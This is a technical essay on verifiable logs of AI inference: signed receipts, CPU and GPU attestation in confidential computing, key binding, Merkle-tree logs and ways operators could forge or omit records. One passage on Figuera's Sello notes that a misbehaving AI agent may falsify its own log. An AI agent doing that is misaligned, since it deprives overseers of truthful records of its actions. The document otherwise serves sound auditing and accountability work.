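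An auditor can check an externally corroborable field only if they have the data to compare it with. The customer has the request and response, but a regulator may have neither. The nonce is useful only to the party that chose it. A matching model digest shows that the receipt refers to M's files. A later section covers whether those files ran.

The serving software copied the CPU measurements into the receipt, so they can't be treated as hardware evidence until someone compares them byte for byte with the validated report. Even if they match, someone still has to decide whether the measured software is acceptable.

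### Naming GPU G

A receipt that follows the draft can't identify GPU G because Tsyrulnikov excludes the standard fields for a permanent device identity, a manufacturer and a hardware model. This avoids the tracking risk described earlier. A receipt also covers only the CPU side. This was true of the one that Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, produced in February 2026 on a Google Cloud server with an H100 GPU.

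An operator could type GPU G's identity into the model version field, which accepts any text. Verifiers would accept the receipt, but the identity would only be the operator's claim, no more reliable than the model's name.

The ban on hardware identifiers also provides limited privacy. The same receipt key signs every receipt from a running environment, so anyone who collects the receipts can link them. Tsyrulnikov suggests rotating the keys where this matters, though each new key needs its own attestation.

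A record that named GPU G would also need the device identity that NVIDIA reports for each GPU used, or a salted digest of it; a digest of the verified GPU result, which includes the nonce, firmware versions and debug status; and evidence that the GPU belonged to the same environment as the CPU. It would also need a statement from the serving software that request 1042 was sent to that GPU. That statement would be self-asserted, because the GPU's report contains nothing about individual requests.

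*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, 2026) proposes a format that could supply part of this. The format combines results for the CPU environment, the guest operating system and each GPU, and has an optional field indicating whether all the parts are provably bound together. A receipt could include a digest of the combined result.

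The proposed format isn't designed to identify a GPU in a log. Its defined GPU fields include the manufacturer and hardware model but no device identity. The sample result does include one, nested inside a comparison with reference values, but an auditor couldn't count on finding it there. The format has an optional field for the GPU's public attestation key, but that key can change after a firmware update. Kostal and colleagues also assume that GPUs don't share confidential data with each other directly, an assumption that doesn't fit a large model split across linked GPUs.

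### AEX and Notarized Agents

*AEX* (March 2026) and Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, differ from Tsyrulnikov's draft mainly in who signs the record.

In AEX, the signer is an issuer that the customer has decided to trust. It may be the model provider, a gateway in front of the provider or a program in a TEE. The issuer signs digests of the request and output and adds them to an ordinary JSON response in one extra field. Customers can require this field, and a service that can't provide it should then return an error rather than an unsigned answer.

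AEX proves less than an attested receipt because it doesn't cover the model's weights or the hardware. A dishonest issuer can also sign whatever it likes. But AEX needs no special hardware and works with existing APIs. In the prototype's tests, all 100 measured runs passed verification, and median verification times ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. The tests used a simulator on one computer, so they give little evidence of how AEX would perform in a busy service.

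Figuera is concerned with AI agents, which call outside services such as databases and payment systems. An agent that misbehaves may also falsify its own log. In Figuera's protocol, called Sello, the outside service signs the record instead:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute a different key.
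2. The service carries out or refuses the action. It then records digests of the input and output, the type of action, the outcome and the time.
3. The service encrypts this record so that only the owner can read it, signs the result and publishes it in a public log.

A signed record takes up 467 bytes however long the input and output are, and creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop. Storage and signing time are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to adoption. Figuera reports that no service had adopted the protocol by the time of publication and that services have little incentive to do so.

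| | Tsyrulnikov | *AEX* | Figuera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Serving software in a CPU's TEE | Trusted issuer at the API | The service an agent calls |
| Content | Digests of request and response | Digests of request, any rewritten request, and output | Digests of an action's input and output |
| Model | Digest of the model's files | Weights not covered | No dedicated field |
| Hardware | CPU only | Not covered | Not covered |
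| Who can read the record | Anyone who has it | Anyone who has it | The agent's owner |

Sello loses most of its main advantage when the outside service is the model API itself, because the service that receives request 1042 belongs to the AI operator, and the operator is the party under suspicion. Sello is more useful for checking what a model did afterwards. If the operator's log shows that model M requested a bank transfer, a receipt signed by the bank would be independent evidence of the transfer.

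### Streamed, rewritten and repeated requests

Many APIs send an answer in small pieces while the model is still generating it. A digest of the complete text wouldn't help a customer whose connection failed halfway through.

AEX uses a chain of digests instead. Let *r* be the digest of the request and *e* the digest of the rewritten request, or *r* again if nobody rewrote it. For a response in *n* pieces, leaving out details of the encoding:

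- *C*₀ = SHA-256(stream label, *r*, *e*)
- *H*ᵢ = SHA-256(chunk label, *i*, piece *i*)
- *C*ᵢ = SHA-256(*C*ᵢ₋₁, *H*ᵢ)

The issuer signs the last value, *C*ₙ. Changing, removing or reordering a piece changes *C*ₙ, and because the chain starts from the request, nobody can attach the answer to a different request. The issuer can also sign intermediate values, so a customer whose connection breaks has proof of the part covered by the last signed value. Intermediate signatures aren't allowed if a gateway has rewritten the output, because the customer then receives different pieces from the ones the original issuer signed.

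To recompute *C*ₙ or Phala's response digest, the customer has to save the pieces as they arrived, not only the assembled text. *C*ₙ changes if a gateway divides the same text differently, and Phala's digest also includes the formatting that separates the pieces in transit.

Tsyrulnikov's request digest treats the request as a single block, and the serving software decides whether that block includes the operator's hidden instructions. If the software hashes the customer's message before adding the instructions, the receipt doesn't cover them. If it adds the instructions first, the customer can't recompute the digest without seeing them.

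The solution is to record one digest for what the customer sent and another for what the model received. AEX supports this and can include a signed record from each trusted intermediary that changed the request. Tsyrulnikov lists separate digests for the customer's input, the operator's instructions, retrieved documents and tool results as possible future additions. A separate, unsalted digest of the operator's instructions would let customers notice changes to them without seeing the text. But neither design can prove that there were no other hidden instructions, because a dishonest signer could leave them out.

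Some changes to a request are harmless, such as a tracking number added by a gateway, so AEX lets the customer choose whether the digest covers the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. With the last option, AEX also records which of the chosen fields were absent. If a customer lists temperature but leaves it unset, and a gateway then inserts a value, the digests no longer match.

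The digest also depends on the exact form of the text. Tsyrulnikov's March version hashed the raw bytes that the serving software received. In the July version, the software defines what it hashes, so the auditor has to find out the definition. Raw bytes are simple to define, but their digest changes if a gateway alters a single space. AEX first converts the JSON to a standard form, which removes differences in spacing and field order.

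Different token sequences can decode to the same text, so repeating the computation exactly requires the tokens themselves. A record designed for that purpose should include digests of the input and output tokens as well as of the text.

If a customer's program receives no answer and sends request 1042 again, the operator may run the model twice. The two receipts would have the same request digest but different IDs. Their response digests would probably differ too, because the model samples tokens at random. If the operator instead returns a stored copy of the first answer, a second receipt would wrongly suggest a second inference.

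Figuera proposes that the owner treat receipts as duplicates of one event if their signer, token, action type, both digests and time to the nearest second match. This removes some duplicates, but it would also merge two separate but identical calls made within the same second. An attempt number in each record would distinguish them. Figuera's records also include errors and refusals, whereas Tsyrulnikov's receipts cover successful inferences, so a failed first attempt at request 1042 might leave no receipt.

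Batching on the GPU doesn't affect the digests, because each request still has its own text. It can affect the memory field, since peak memory may reflect the whole batch. If a customer puts many questions into one request and the operator hashes them together, the customer has to reveal every question to prove what one of them was. A separate digest for each question would avoid this.

### Guessing a short request from its digest

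A digest hides a text only if the text is hard to guess. Suppose a clinic always sends the same question and changes only a four-digit patient number. Anyone who knows the wording and has a receipt can hash all 10,000 versions almost instantly and see which one matches. Yes-or-no answers are even easier to guess, unless the response also contains something unpredictable, such as a random ID.

The usual defence is a salt, a random secret value that the software hashes together with the text. An observer then has to guess that value too, which is practically impossible if the salt is long enough.

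Tsyrulnikov suggests salting with either the nonce or a random value that the issuer keeps. The nonce is a poor choice because anyone who reads the receipt can see it. AEX has the same limitation. It can mix the customer's nonce into the request digest, which prevents people from recognising repeated requests by their digests. But the signed response includes the nonce, so someone with the whole response can still test guesses about the request.

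Salting also makes legitimate checks harder. A customer who kept request 1042 cannot recompute its digest without the salt. If only the operator has the salt, the operator can block a check by losing it or refusing to reveal it. It is safer to send the customer the salt with the response but outside the receipt. The customer can then check the digest and later show the salt to an auditor. Tsyrulnikov's draft requires any format that uses salts to specify how authorised readers get them, but does not define a method itself.

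The salt should have a fixed length or a length prefix. Otherwise the operator could move characters between the salt and the request, as in the dosage example, and present a different request with the same digest.

Figuera encrypts the whole record instead of using salts. The owner can decrypt it and check ordinary digests, which outsiders never see. Outsiders can still see which service signed each record and which records came from the same authorisation token, so they can count an agent's calls. An owner who loses the decryption key can't read past records.

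## How the signing key is tied to the CPU and the GPU

Entry 1042 names GPU G and has a valid signature, so a reader could easily assume that GPU G signed it. In the systems described so far, GPUs sign only their own attestation reports. Software signs the inference records, and in the attested systems that software runs in an environment protected by the CPU. Three keys are involved:

| Key | Where it is | What it signs | When |
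|---|---|---|---|
| GPU attestation key | In the GPU | The GPU's attestation report | When someone requests a report |
| CPU attestation key | In the CPU platform | The CPU's quote | When software in the CVM requests a quote |
| Receipt key | In the CVM's memory | Inference receipts | After each response |

An operator could make it look as if the GPU had signed an inference. NVIDIA's attestation uses a 32-byte nonce, the same length as a SHA-256 digest, so the operator could submit the digest of request 1042 as the nonce, and GPU G would sign a report containing it. Because the GPU has no way to check where a nonce comes from, the report would show only that someone had computed the digest before the GPU signed, not that the GPU had processed the request.

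The auditor therefore needs two links, one from the receipt key to the CVM and one from the CVM to the GPU.

### The receipt key in the CPU's quote

An Intel quote has a 64-byte custom field, which software in the CVM can fill with any value. Tsyrulnikov's draft uses it to tie the receipt key to the CVM:

1. The serving software creates the receipt key inside the CVM and keeps the private half there.
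2. It computes a digest that covers the public half and requests a quote with this digest in the custom field.
3. The platform adds the CVM's measurements and signs the quote.
4. A verifier checks the signature and certificates, recomputes the digest from the public key that the operator supplies, and rejects the quote if the two digests differ.

On Intel servers, signing happens outside the CVM. The security company CENSUS tested Intel CPUs with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud, and explains in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that the CVM can only produce a report that is valid on the same machine. The CVM passes this report to a small Intel program with its own protected memory. The program signs the final quote with a key derived from a secret in the chip.

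In Tsyrulnikov's draft, the software computes the digest with SHA-512, whose 64-byte output exactly fills the field. It hashes a domain label, the platform's name, a protocol version, the public key that protects the connection to the customer, the receipt key, a nonce and, optionally, a digest of further evidence about the platform. Length prefixes mark where each item ends, which prevents the kind of ambiguity in the dosage example.

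The quote contains only the digest, so the operator must also store every input to the hash. An auditor who has the quote and the receipt key but not the nonce can't repeat the check. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, another type of TEE, avoid this problem because the signed document has room for the public key itself.

A matching digest shows that software in the CVM put this key's digest into the quote, but not that the software created the key. If the program copied a value from an outside request into the quote, an operator could supply the digest of a key stored on an ordinary laptop. To check for this, the auditor has to identify the program from the measurements, and someone has to have read its code.

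The auditor also has to find the right measurement. Intel's quote has one register for the CVM's initial contents and four for software that loads later. Tsyrulnikov warns that the registers identifying the application may be optional in a receipt, so a verifier should require them. But in CENSUS's setup, some of the four later registers stayed at zero, as CENSUS expected for a CVM that starts from a single combined system image. Because the register to check varies between setups, the operator should document which one covers the serving software and the GPU driver.

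### Key substitution

Suppose the operator creates a key on a laptop and signs a false version of entry 1042 with it. The entry includes the digest of a genuine quote from a well-configured server. The signature and the quote are both valid, so an auditor who checks them but doesn't compare the key with the quote's custom field would accept the entry.

In Tsyrulnikov's version of this attack, the attacker breaks in and copies the private receipt key out of the serving software. The attacker then obtains a fresh quote from an environment that may be running different software, signs receipts with the stolen key, and cites the new quote. Comparing the key with the quote's custom field exposes this too. If the attacker has also put the stolen key's digest into the new quote, the measurements should reveal the different software.

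These checks don't help if the thief cites the original quote, which contains the digest of the stolen key. Key binding shows which environment attested to the key at the start, but not whether anyone has copied it since. Software that never exports the key makes theft harder. Creating a new key at every restart limits the number of receipts a thief can forge, provided verifiers stop accepting the old key.

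The receipt key should also have only one purpose. If the serving software also used it to sign login tokens whose contents outsiders could influence, an attacker might get the software to sign bytes that a verifier would accept as a receipt. Tsyrulnikov's draft therefore forbids using the key for anything else, including encrypted connections and signing audit logs. Software that needs another signing key has to create and attest it separately.

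The draft's reference implementation doesn't yet complete this chain on a GPU server. It fully enforces the binding only on Nitro Enclaves. On servers that use Intel's TEE, including Google's H100 servers, the receipt refers to a quote made at start-up, and the binding to the receipt key is in separate evidence. Under the draft's rules, nobody may present such receipts as proof that they came from a TEE. The receipts from the February 2026 test on an H100 server therefore count only as a signed application log.

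### The encrypted session with the GPU

The driver runs inside the CVM and connects it to the GPU by opening a session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive all their other keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100, with separate keys for different kinds of traffic and, in most cases, for each direction. CENSUS also counted 44 keys in use.

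The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory, so software in the CVM encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it there. The host can see the buffer and interfere with it, but it doesn't have the encryption keys, and counters prevent it from replaying old encrypted data.

Gu and colleagues tested how well this works by intercepting traffic on a server with AMD CPUs and one H100 assigned to the CVM. They identified six data paths:

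| Data path | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but the host can read and change queue positions |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The contents are encrypted, but timing may reveal the size of large transfers |
| Reports of memory faults | The contents are encrypted, but the host can see when a new fault occurs |
| Shared memory management | Most of it is protected, but some data in the set-up channel is exposed |
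| Erasing GPU memory | Commands are signed but readable, and the host can change completion signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the relevant software is closed-source |

Most of these leaks are a bigger problem for privacy than for an inference log. The command queue is the exception, because a host that changes the queue positions could reorder, repeat or drop commands even though it can't read or forge their contents. Gu and colleagues consider this a possible partial loss of integrity, but they don't demonstrate an attack that changes a model's answer. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

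CUDA matters most for inference because it moves the model's weights, the customer's data and the programs that process them. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA software fetch encryption keys from the driver, but they had to infer what the software did with them.

A later performance study, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), offers some support for their inference. Asad and Grunseid monitored the decryption software while copying 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the CPU. They recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, which suggests that bulk data on this path is encrypted. But they weren't testing security, and their result doesn't show that everything on the path has the same protection.

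### From the quote to GPU G

The auditor can now try to get from the signature on entry 1042 to GPU G. The argument needs all of these premises:

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A genuine CPU with current security updates produced the quote, and debugging was off | The quote's signature, certificates and status fields |
| Approved software, including the GPU driver, was running in the CVM | The measurements and reference values |
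| The quote commits to the key that signed entry 1042 | The digest in the custom field |
| The software created that key and never released it | The software's code |
| The driver opened its encrypted session with the same GPU that signed the attestation report | The driver's code and NVIDIA's design |
| The software checked GPU G's report before serving, and would have stopped if the check had failed | The software's code |
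| The software sent request 1042 to GPU G | The software's code |

If all of these conditions hold, the auditor can conclude that software connected to GPU G signed the entry and used that GPU for the request, but not that the GPU ran model M.

The auditor can check the quote, the measurements and the digest directly. NVIDIA's signature proves that GPU G exists and started with approved firmware. Apart from GPU G's own report, everything the auditor learns about the GPU, including its connection to request 1042, comes from the code running in the CVM.

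The GPU's report doesn't attest to the driver, so the driver is the weakest part of this argument unless the CPU measurements cover it. CENSUS points out that a malicious driver could tamper with the SPDM session or the encryption. It recommends checking the driver from the CPU side, for example with a Linux feature that verifies the system disk against a known digest.

The whole argument fails if the CPU environment is compromised. Gu and colleagues note that the CVM fully controls the GPU's configuration, so anyone who takes over the CVM can also undermine the GPU's protection. They cite a dozen studies that found security flaws in AMD's and Intel's CVM technology. Someone who obtained a valid CPU attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack covered later, could forge a quote with the expected measurements and any receipt key. GPU G's report would still be genuine, but it would no longer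 be evidence about entry 1042.

Intel (2026) likewise says in the documentation for its verification service that a GPU isn't a complete TEE for confidential computing on its own, and it recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together. Intel sells the CPUs in question, so it has an interest in this advice, but the technical reason is sound.

### A genuine GPU in the wrong server

Attesting the CPU and the GPU separately doesn't show that they work together. Suppose an operator has two servers. Server A has a CVM that signs receipts but sends its work to an accelerator that the operator can tamper with. Server B has a genuine H100 that sits idle. The operator gives the auditor the quote from Server A and the GPU report from Server B. Both pass every check, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the H100 answered the requests.

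This is possible only if the software on server A cooperates or doesn't check its GPU. An auditor who knows from the measurements that A's software won't start without a local, attested GPU can rule this out. Two valid results alone aren't enough to do so.

A composite token proves that someone submitted CPU and GPU evidence together, but it doesn't by itself prove that one machine produced both. Intel's service accepts both pieces of evidence in one request, checks the CPU part, normally forwards the GPU part to NVIDIA, and returns both results in one signed token. But the client software collects the two pieces independently, and Intel's description allows the GPU to be on a remote server.

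The simplest improvement is a shared nonce, a random value that the auditor chooses and requires in both the CPU's quote and the GPU's report. This prevents the operator from combining a new quote with an old GPU report. It doesn't prove that the devices are in the same server, because the operator can forward the nonce to another server and collect a fresh GPU report there within seconds.

Software can link the GPU to the CPU more strongly by collecting the GPU's report first and putting a digest of it in the custom field of the CPU's quote. The operator then can't substitute another GPU's report afterwards. Tsyrulnikov's draft allows this through its optional digest of further platform evidence, but doesn't require that evidence to cover the GPU.

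This method still depends on how the software got the report. A program that requests the report from its own driver will normally commit to the GPU it uses, but one that accepts a report over the network could commit to the GPU in server B instead. The digest records which report the software chose, and the auditor has to read the code to determine whether it chose the right one. The operator also needs a new quote whenever a GPU is replaced, because the old quote commits to the old GPU.

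The July 2026 version of Kostal and colleagues' composite format offers a standard way to report the link. One optional field records whether all the components are bound together, as "true", "false" or "unknown". Another optional field can hold a nonce shared by all the evidence. The format assumes that the set of GPUs stays fixed after start-up, so adding a GPU to a running CVM would require a new attestation.

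An auditor should check that the value is "true" and ask how the verifier determined it, because the draft doesn't prescribe a method. The draft's sample token marks all the components as bound but doesn't include the optional shared nonce. The token's overall status is "affirming", even though another field lists the CPU platform's security level as "OutOfDate". These are only example values, but an auditor who read just the summary fields of a real token like this would miss that the CPU platform was out of date.

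The proposal targets Microsoft's Azure cloud and is at an early stage. Kostal and colleagues submitted it as an individual draft, and the IETF's page for the May 2026 version shows no assigned publication stream.

Direct device assignment would change the hardware connection, using TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) to govern how a device joins a CVM. A trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU, checks its measurements and passes the evidence to the CVM, which decides whether to accept it. Once accepted, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory without a staging buffer, and hardware encrypts the link between them.

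This would make it much harder for the host to swap the GPU or interfere with its traffic. An auditor would still have to trust the CVM's software, which decides whether to accept the device and where to send each request, and would need evidence that the CVM was using this mode. The format proposed by Kostal and colleagues has a field for recording the purpose of a GPU's attestation, which could distinguish direct assignment from the older method.

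NVIDIA's GPUs don't seem to use direct assignment yet. According to the release notes for NVIDIA's driver version 590, as cited by Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still rely on staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid also found staging buffers in their June 2026 tests, which used the newer version 595. Linux added its first support for the link encryption and device authentication that direct assignment needs in February 2026. For now, composite tokens are available as a service, while the stronger forms of binding depend on each operator's own software.

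### CENSUS's test on Google Cloud

CENSUS built a working chain from a customer to an H100 in April 2025. It had to join the CPU and GPU steps by hand because Intel's composite attestation didn't work on Google Cloud at the time. By June 2026, Intel listed composite attestation as available on customers' own hardware and with some cloud providers.

In CENSUS's setup, the client sends a nonce to a server program in the CVM. The program creates a key pair and a certificate, then requests a quote whose custom field covers the nonce and a digest of the certificate. The client checks the quote and opens an encrypted connection, confirming that the other end uses the same certificate. Over this connection, the client asks for the GPU's attestation. The server program checks that the GPU is in confidential mode and not in developer mode, obtains NVIDIA's signed result and returns it. The client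 checks that result before it uploads any work.

The encrypted connection is the valuable part of this design because it shows that the GPU result came through the CVM described in the quote. But the server program chooses the GPU's nonce, so the client has to trust that program to get a fresh report from the GPU. The client also has to trust it that the GPU is attached to that CVM. Sending the client's own nonce to the GPU would let the client check that the report is fresh, but not that the GPU is attached to the CVM.

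CENSUS also examined how much of the supporting software an outsider could verify. It rebuilt Intel's quote-signing program from source code and got a matching measurement. It couldn't do the same for the Intel module that isolates CVMs, because Intel offered no way to reproduce it. Google let customers verify the CVM's start-up firmware but didn't publish the source code. An auditor can therefore confirm that these components are the versions the companies approved, but can't inspect everything in them.

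CENSUS adds that Intel could re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain, because Intel can derive the private key that certifies each platform's attestation key. CENSUS considers such tampering unlikely. It also found a bug in Intel's verification service and reported it to Intel. It advises clients to compare the service's result with the original quote, so a log's operator should keep the quote as well as the verifier's token.

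### Venice's chain of machines

In a large service, the machine that talks to the customer may not be the one with the GPU. The encrypted tier of Venice, a company that sells access to AI models, works this way. Its customers can check an Intel quote before sending a prompt. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* examines what that quote covers. Bednar wrote a program that customers can use to reach this tier, and so knows the service in detail but also has some interest in it.

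The customer's encryption ends at a gateway operated by Phala, which decrypts the prompt inside a TEE and passes it to a router. The router passes it to a server with a GPU. The gateway is supposed to check the next machine's attestation and tie the encrypted connection between them to the key in that attestation. The customer sees only the gateway's account of this check, so they have to trust the gateway's code. Bednar verified the chain as far as the second machine.

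Several findings weaken this chain:

- The gateway builds part of its code when it starts, using stored files from earlier builds, so the measurements don't identify the exact program that runs.
- Someone may be able to add a key that gives full remote access to the gateway, and the attestation doesn't reveal whether anyone has.
- The gateway records the result of its check on the next machine, but on Venice's route it doesn't necessarily stop if the check fails.
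- The attested claims don't cover the serving software or the model's weights.

Each of these problems undermines an assumption the auditor of entry 1042 would need to make. Without exact measurements, nobody knows which code to read. An administrator with full access could change the software or copy its keys after attestation. If the service keeps running after a failed check, an answer from the gateway doesn't show that the next machine passed.

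Bednar still thinks the system gives customers much more evidence than an ordinary promise not to keep logs. That seems reasonable for privacy, which is Venice's selling point, but the same evidence would only weakly support a claim about a specific GPU. If the gateway signed the receipts, it would be signing them two machines away from the GPU, and the auditor would need evidence for every step in between.

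Venice probably isn't unusual in covering only parts of the path. Bednar describes Andrew Miller's public dashboard, which tests about twenty such services every day, and says Miller's separate report on Venice reached the same overall conclusion.

### Why one attestation covers many requests

Confidential mode protects every request, so its overhead is continuous. Measurements of that overhead vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduced an H100's throughput by 4–8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports larger losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two other models.

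Asad and Grunseid offer a partial explanation. On B200 GPUs, they measured losses of about 1–3% with well-configured software but 30–40% with standard configurations. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but they also identified a mechanism. Confidential mode adds at least 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits work to the GPU.

One test imitated generating one token for each of eight requests. When the CPU submitted about 181 pieces of work separately, confidential mode increased the time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software grouped the work into a single submission, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. Software configuration could therefore account for much of the difference between studies, and an operator would need to test its own service before assuming the lowest figure.

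Attestation takes far longer per use. *EnclaveX* (2026), which proposes a system for confidential AI, reports that the standard attestation of an Intel CVM with an H200 GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. It probably takes longer in practice, because the test skipped part of the quote's verification and ran some supporting services on the same machine to avoid delays.

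Signing a receipt is much faster than attestation. The attestation took roughly 2,500 times as long as creating one of Figuera's records on a laptop, although the two were timed on different hardware.

If each attestation takes 1.16 seconds, a server that answers ten requests a second and attests itself for each one would need 11.6 seconds of attestation for every second of service. Attesting itself once an hour would spread the 1.16 seconds over 36,000 requests, or about 32 microseconds per request.

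Attesting every request would also make the service depend on other companies. Intel's composite service returns no token if NVIDIA's verifier is unavailable, and Intel warns that NVIDIA may limit the number of requests from customers without an access key. A local verifier reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

The operator would gain little from attesting on every request, because a GPU report made during request 1042 contains no more information about that request than one made at start-up. Its main advantage would be that it is more recent. The operator can get most of that benefit by attesting at regular intervals, and can create a new receipt key each time. Attestation takes about a second, so a new key every hour would add almost no overhead, and a thief who copied one could forge receipts for only that hour if verifiers enforced the limit.

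## Whether the log is complete and its times are right

So far the auditor has examined entry 1042 on its own. Even if every entry in a log has a valid signature, the operator could delete entries, reorder them or hand over only the convenient ones. A log needs a structure that connects its entries, but the usual structures prevent only some of these changes.

### Hash chains

The simplest structure is a hash chain, in which every new value depends on the one before. *AEX* connects the pieces of a streamed response in the same way. If *d*ᵢ is the digest of entry *i*, the chain's value after that entry is:

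*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *d*ᵢ)

If the operator alters entry 1042, *h*₁₀₄₂ changes and so does every later value. Anyone who saved a later value, even a single 32-byte digest from the end of the day, can detect the alteration. But if nobody outside the company saved one, the operator can alter the entry and recompute the rest of the chain in seconds. A hash chain therefore protects the log only up to the latest value that someone outside the company has saved.

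Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that entry 1042 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the auditor needs the digests of all 998,958 later entries, about 32 MB of data.

### A Merkle tree with eight entries

A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hundred bytes. The log's keeper hashes each entry, hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single digest remains. This last digest is the root, which the keeper signs. For a log of eight entries:

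| Level | Digests |
|---|---|
| Entries | D₁, D₂, D₃, D₄, D₅, D₆, D₇, D₈ |
| Pairs | D₁₂, D₃₄, D₅₆, D₇₈ |
| Fours | D₁₂₃₄, D₅₆₇₈ |
| Root | R₈ |

Suppose an auditor has entry 6 and the signed root. The keeper supplies three digests, D₅, D₇₈ and D₁₂₃₄, and the auditor does the following:

1. Hash entry 6 to get D₆.
2. Hash D₅ with D₆ to get D₅₆.
3. Hash D₅₆ with D₇₈ to get D₅₆₇₈.
4. Hash D₁₂₃₄ with D₅₆₇₈ and compare the result with R₈.

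If they match, entry 6 is in the tree at that position. The three digests are called an inclusion proof. To forge one, the keeper would have to find different data with the same digest.

Doubling the log adds only one digest to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries contains about 20 digests, or 640 bytes, and the proof for a billion entries contains about 30. The auditor sees digests of other customers' entries but not the entries themselves.

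The keeper should use different domain labels for hashing entries and hashing pairs. Otherwise the keeper could join D₅ and D₆ and present the result as a single entry.

### Consistency proofs and split views

The root changes whenever the keeper adds an entry, so an auditor who saved an old root needs to know that the new tree extends the old one. A consistency proof shows this. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight:

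- R₆ = SHA-256(D₁₂₃₄, D₅₆)
- R₈ = SHA-256(D₁₂₃₄, SHA-256(D₅₆, D₇₈))

The keeper supplies D₁₂₃₄, D₅₆ and D₇₈, and the auditor uses them to recompute the old and new roots. If the keeper had altered entry 3 in the meantime, D₁₂₃₄ would be different, and no three digests would produce both roots.

A dishonest keeper can get around this by maintaining two trees, one for the customer that contains entry 1042 and one for the auditor that doesn't. All the proofs from each tree are valid. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a split view and distinguishes it from a rollback, in which the keeper shows someone an older version of the log that was once genuine.

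Neither the customer nor the auditor can detect a split view alone, but they can by comparing roots. If both have a signed root for a log of 5,000 entries and the roots differ, the signatures prove that the keeper presented two versions of the log. Independent witnesses can make this comparison routine. A witness signs a root only after checking that it extends the last one the witness signed, and readers refuse roots without enough witness signatures. Readers must then trust the witnesses not to collude with the keeper.

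The alternative is to run the log's software in a TEE, which keeps the latest state where the operator can't change it. Shiina and colleagues give the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) and Nimble as examples. Readers no longer need witnesses, but they have to trust the hardware. This also protects each log only separately, so an operator could run two such logs with the same approved software and show each to different people.

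An operator could also send its records to an outside log. The IETF's SCITT framework (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) defines a service that accepts signed statements and returns inclusion proofs, which SCITT confusingly calls "receipts". Tsyrulnikov's draft suggests wrapping an inference receipt in an outer signed statement with the extra fields that a SCITT service needs to decide whether to accept it. The draft doesn't define this wrapper, so two operators could build incompatible ones.

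### A ninth inference that nobody submitted

An auditor wants to know that the entries are unaltered and in order, and that none is missing. Inclusion proofs and saved roots show that nobody has altered an entry since the log accepted it. Consistency proofs show that the entries are still in the order in which they arrived, but a slow server might submit request 1042 after request 1043.

Neither kind of proof shows that the log is complete. Suppose the operator runs nine inferences and submits records of eight. The tree has the same entries, root and proofs as it would if the ninth inference had never happened. The serving software may have signed a valid receipt for the ninth, but the receipt can't reveal the omission if nobody outside the company has it.

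The sequence number in Tsyrulnikov's receipts can reveal some missing receipts. It should rise by one with each receipt, so a jump from 511 to 513 suggests that one is missing. But if the operator withholds the last few receipts of a session, the remaining numbers show no gap. The number also resets when the software restarts, so the operator could start a server, answer 300 requests, shut it down and withhold all of that session's receipts. Compromised software can also put any number in a receipt.

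Tsyrulnikov lists several possible remedies but doesn't fully specify any of them. One is a manifest for each session, which could state how many receipts the software issued. This would expose receipts missing from the end of a session, but not a whole missing session. A server that crashes may also leave no manifest, and an operator can make a server crash.

### Counters that survive restarts

A counter that continued across restarts would expose a missing session, but the software would have to store the count outside the CVM's memory, which is lost at shutdown. If the software saves the count to disk, the operator can restore yesterday's copy of the disk, even if it is encrypted and signed. The software then issues the same numbers again, and the operator can keep whichever of the day's two logs looks better.

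The count therefore has to be kept somewhere the operator can't turn it back, such as in a hardware counter or, as in CCF and Nimble, a group of TEEs on separate machines. When one machine in the group restarts, it has to pass attestation before the others give it the current state. This approach assumes the operator can't clone or roll back the protected state. An operator who owns all the machines can still switch them off, but this should make the log unavailable rather than reset the count.

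A counter also covers only software that uses it, so it would miss a spare server running ordinary serving software.

### Logging before release

A stricter rule makes logging a condition of answering. The serving software submits the record, waits for the log to confirm it and only then releases the response. CORDE, a system that Shiina and colleagues published in November 2026, enforces this order, although it records disclosures of data rather than inferences.

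An AI agent running in a CVM often has to send data out, such as a web search based on a user's private question. CORDE keeps all data derived from the user's input inside the CVM unless the software first "declares" it by recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. An inference system could apply the same rule to the model's response, logging it before it leaves the CVM.

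CORDE runs the inference service and the log, which it calls a ledger, in separate TEEs. A disclosure has three steps:

1. The inference service sends the declaration to the ledger.
2. The ledger adds it to its permanent history, gives it the next number in that user's sequence and confirms.
3. The inference service sends the data to the recipient. If no confirmation arrives, it sends nothing.

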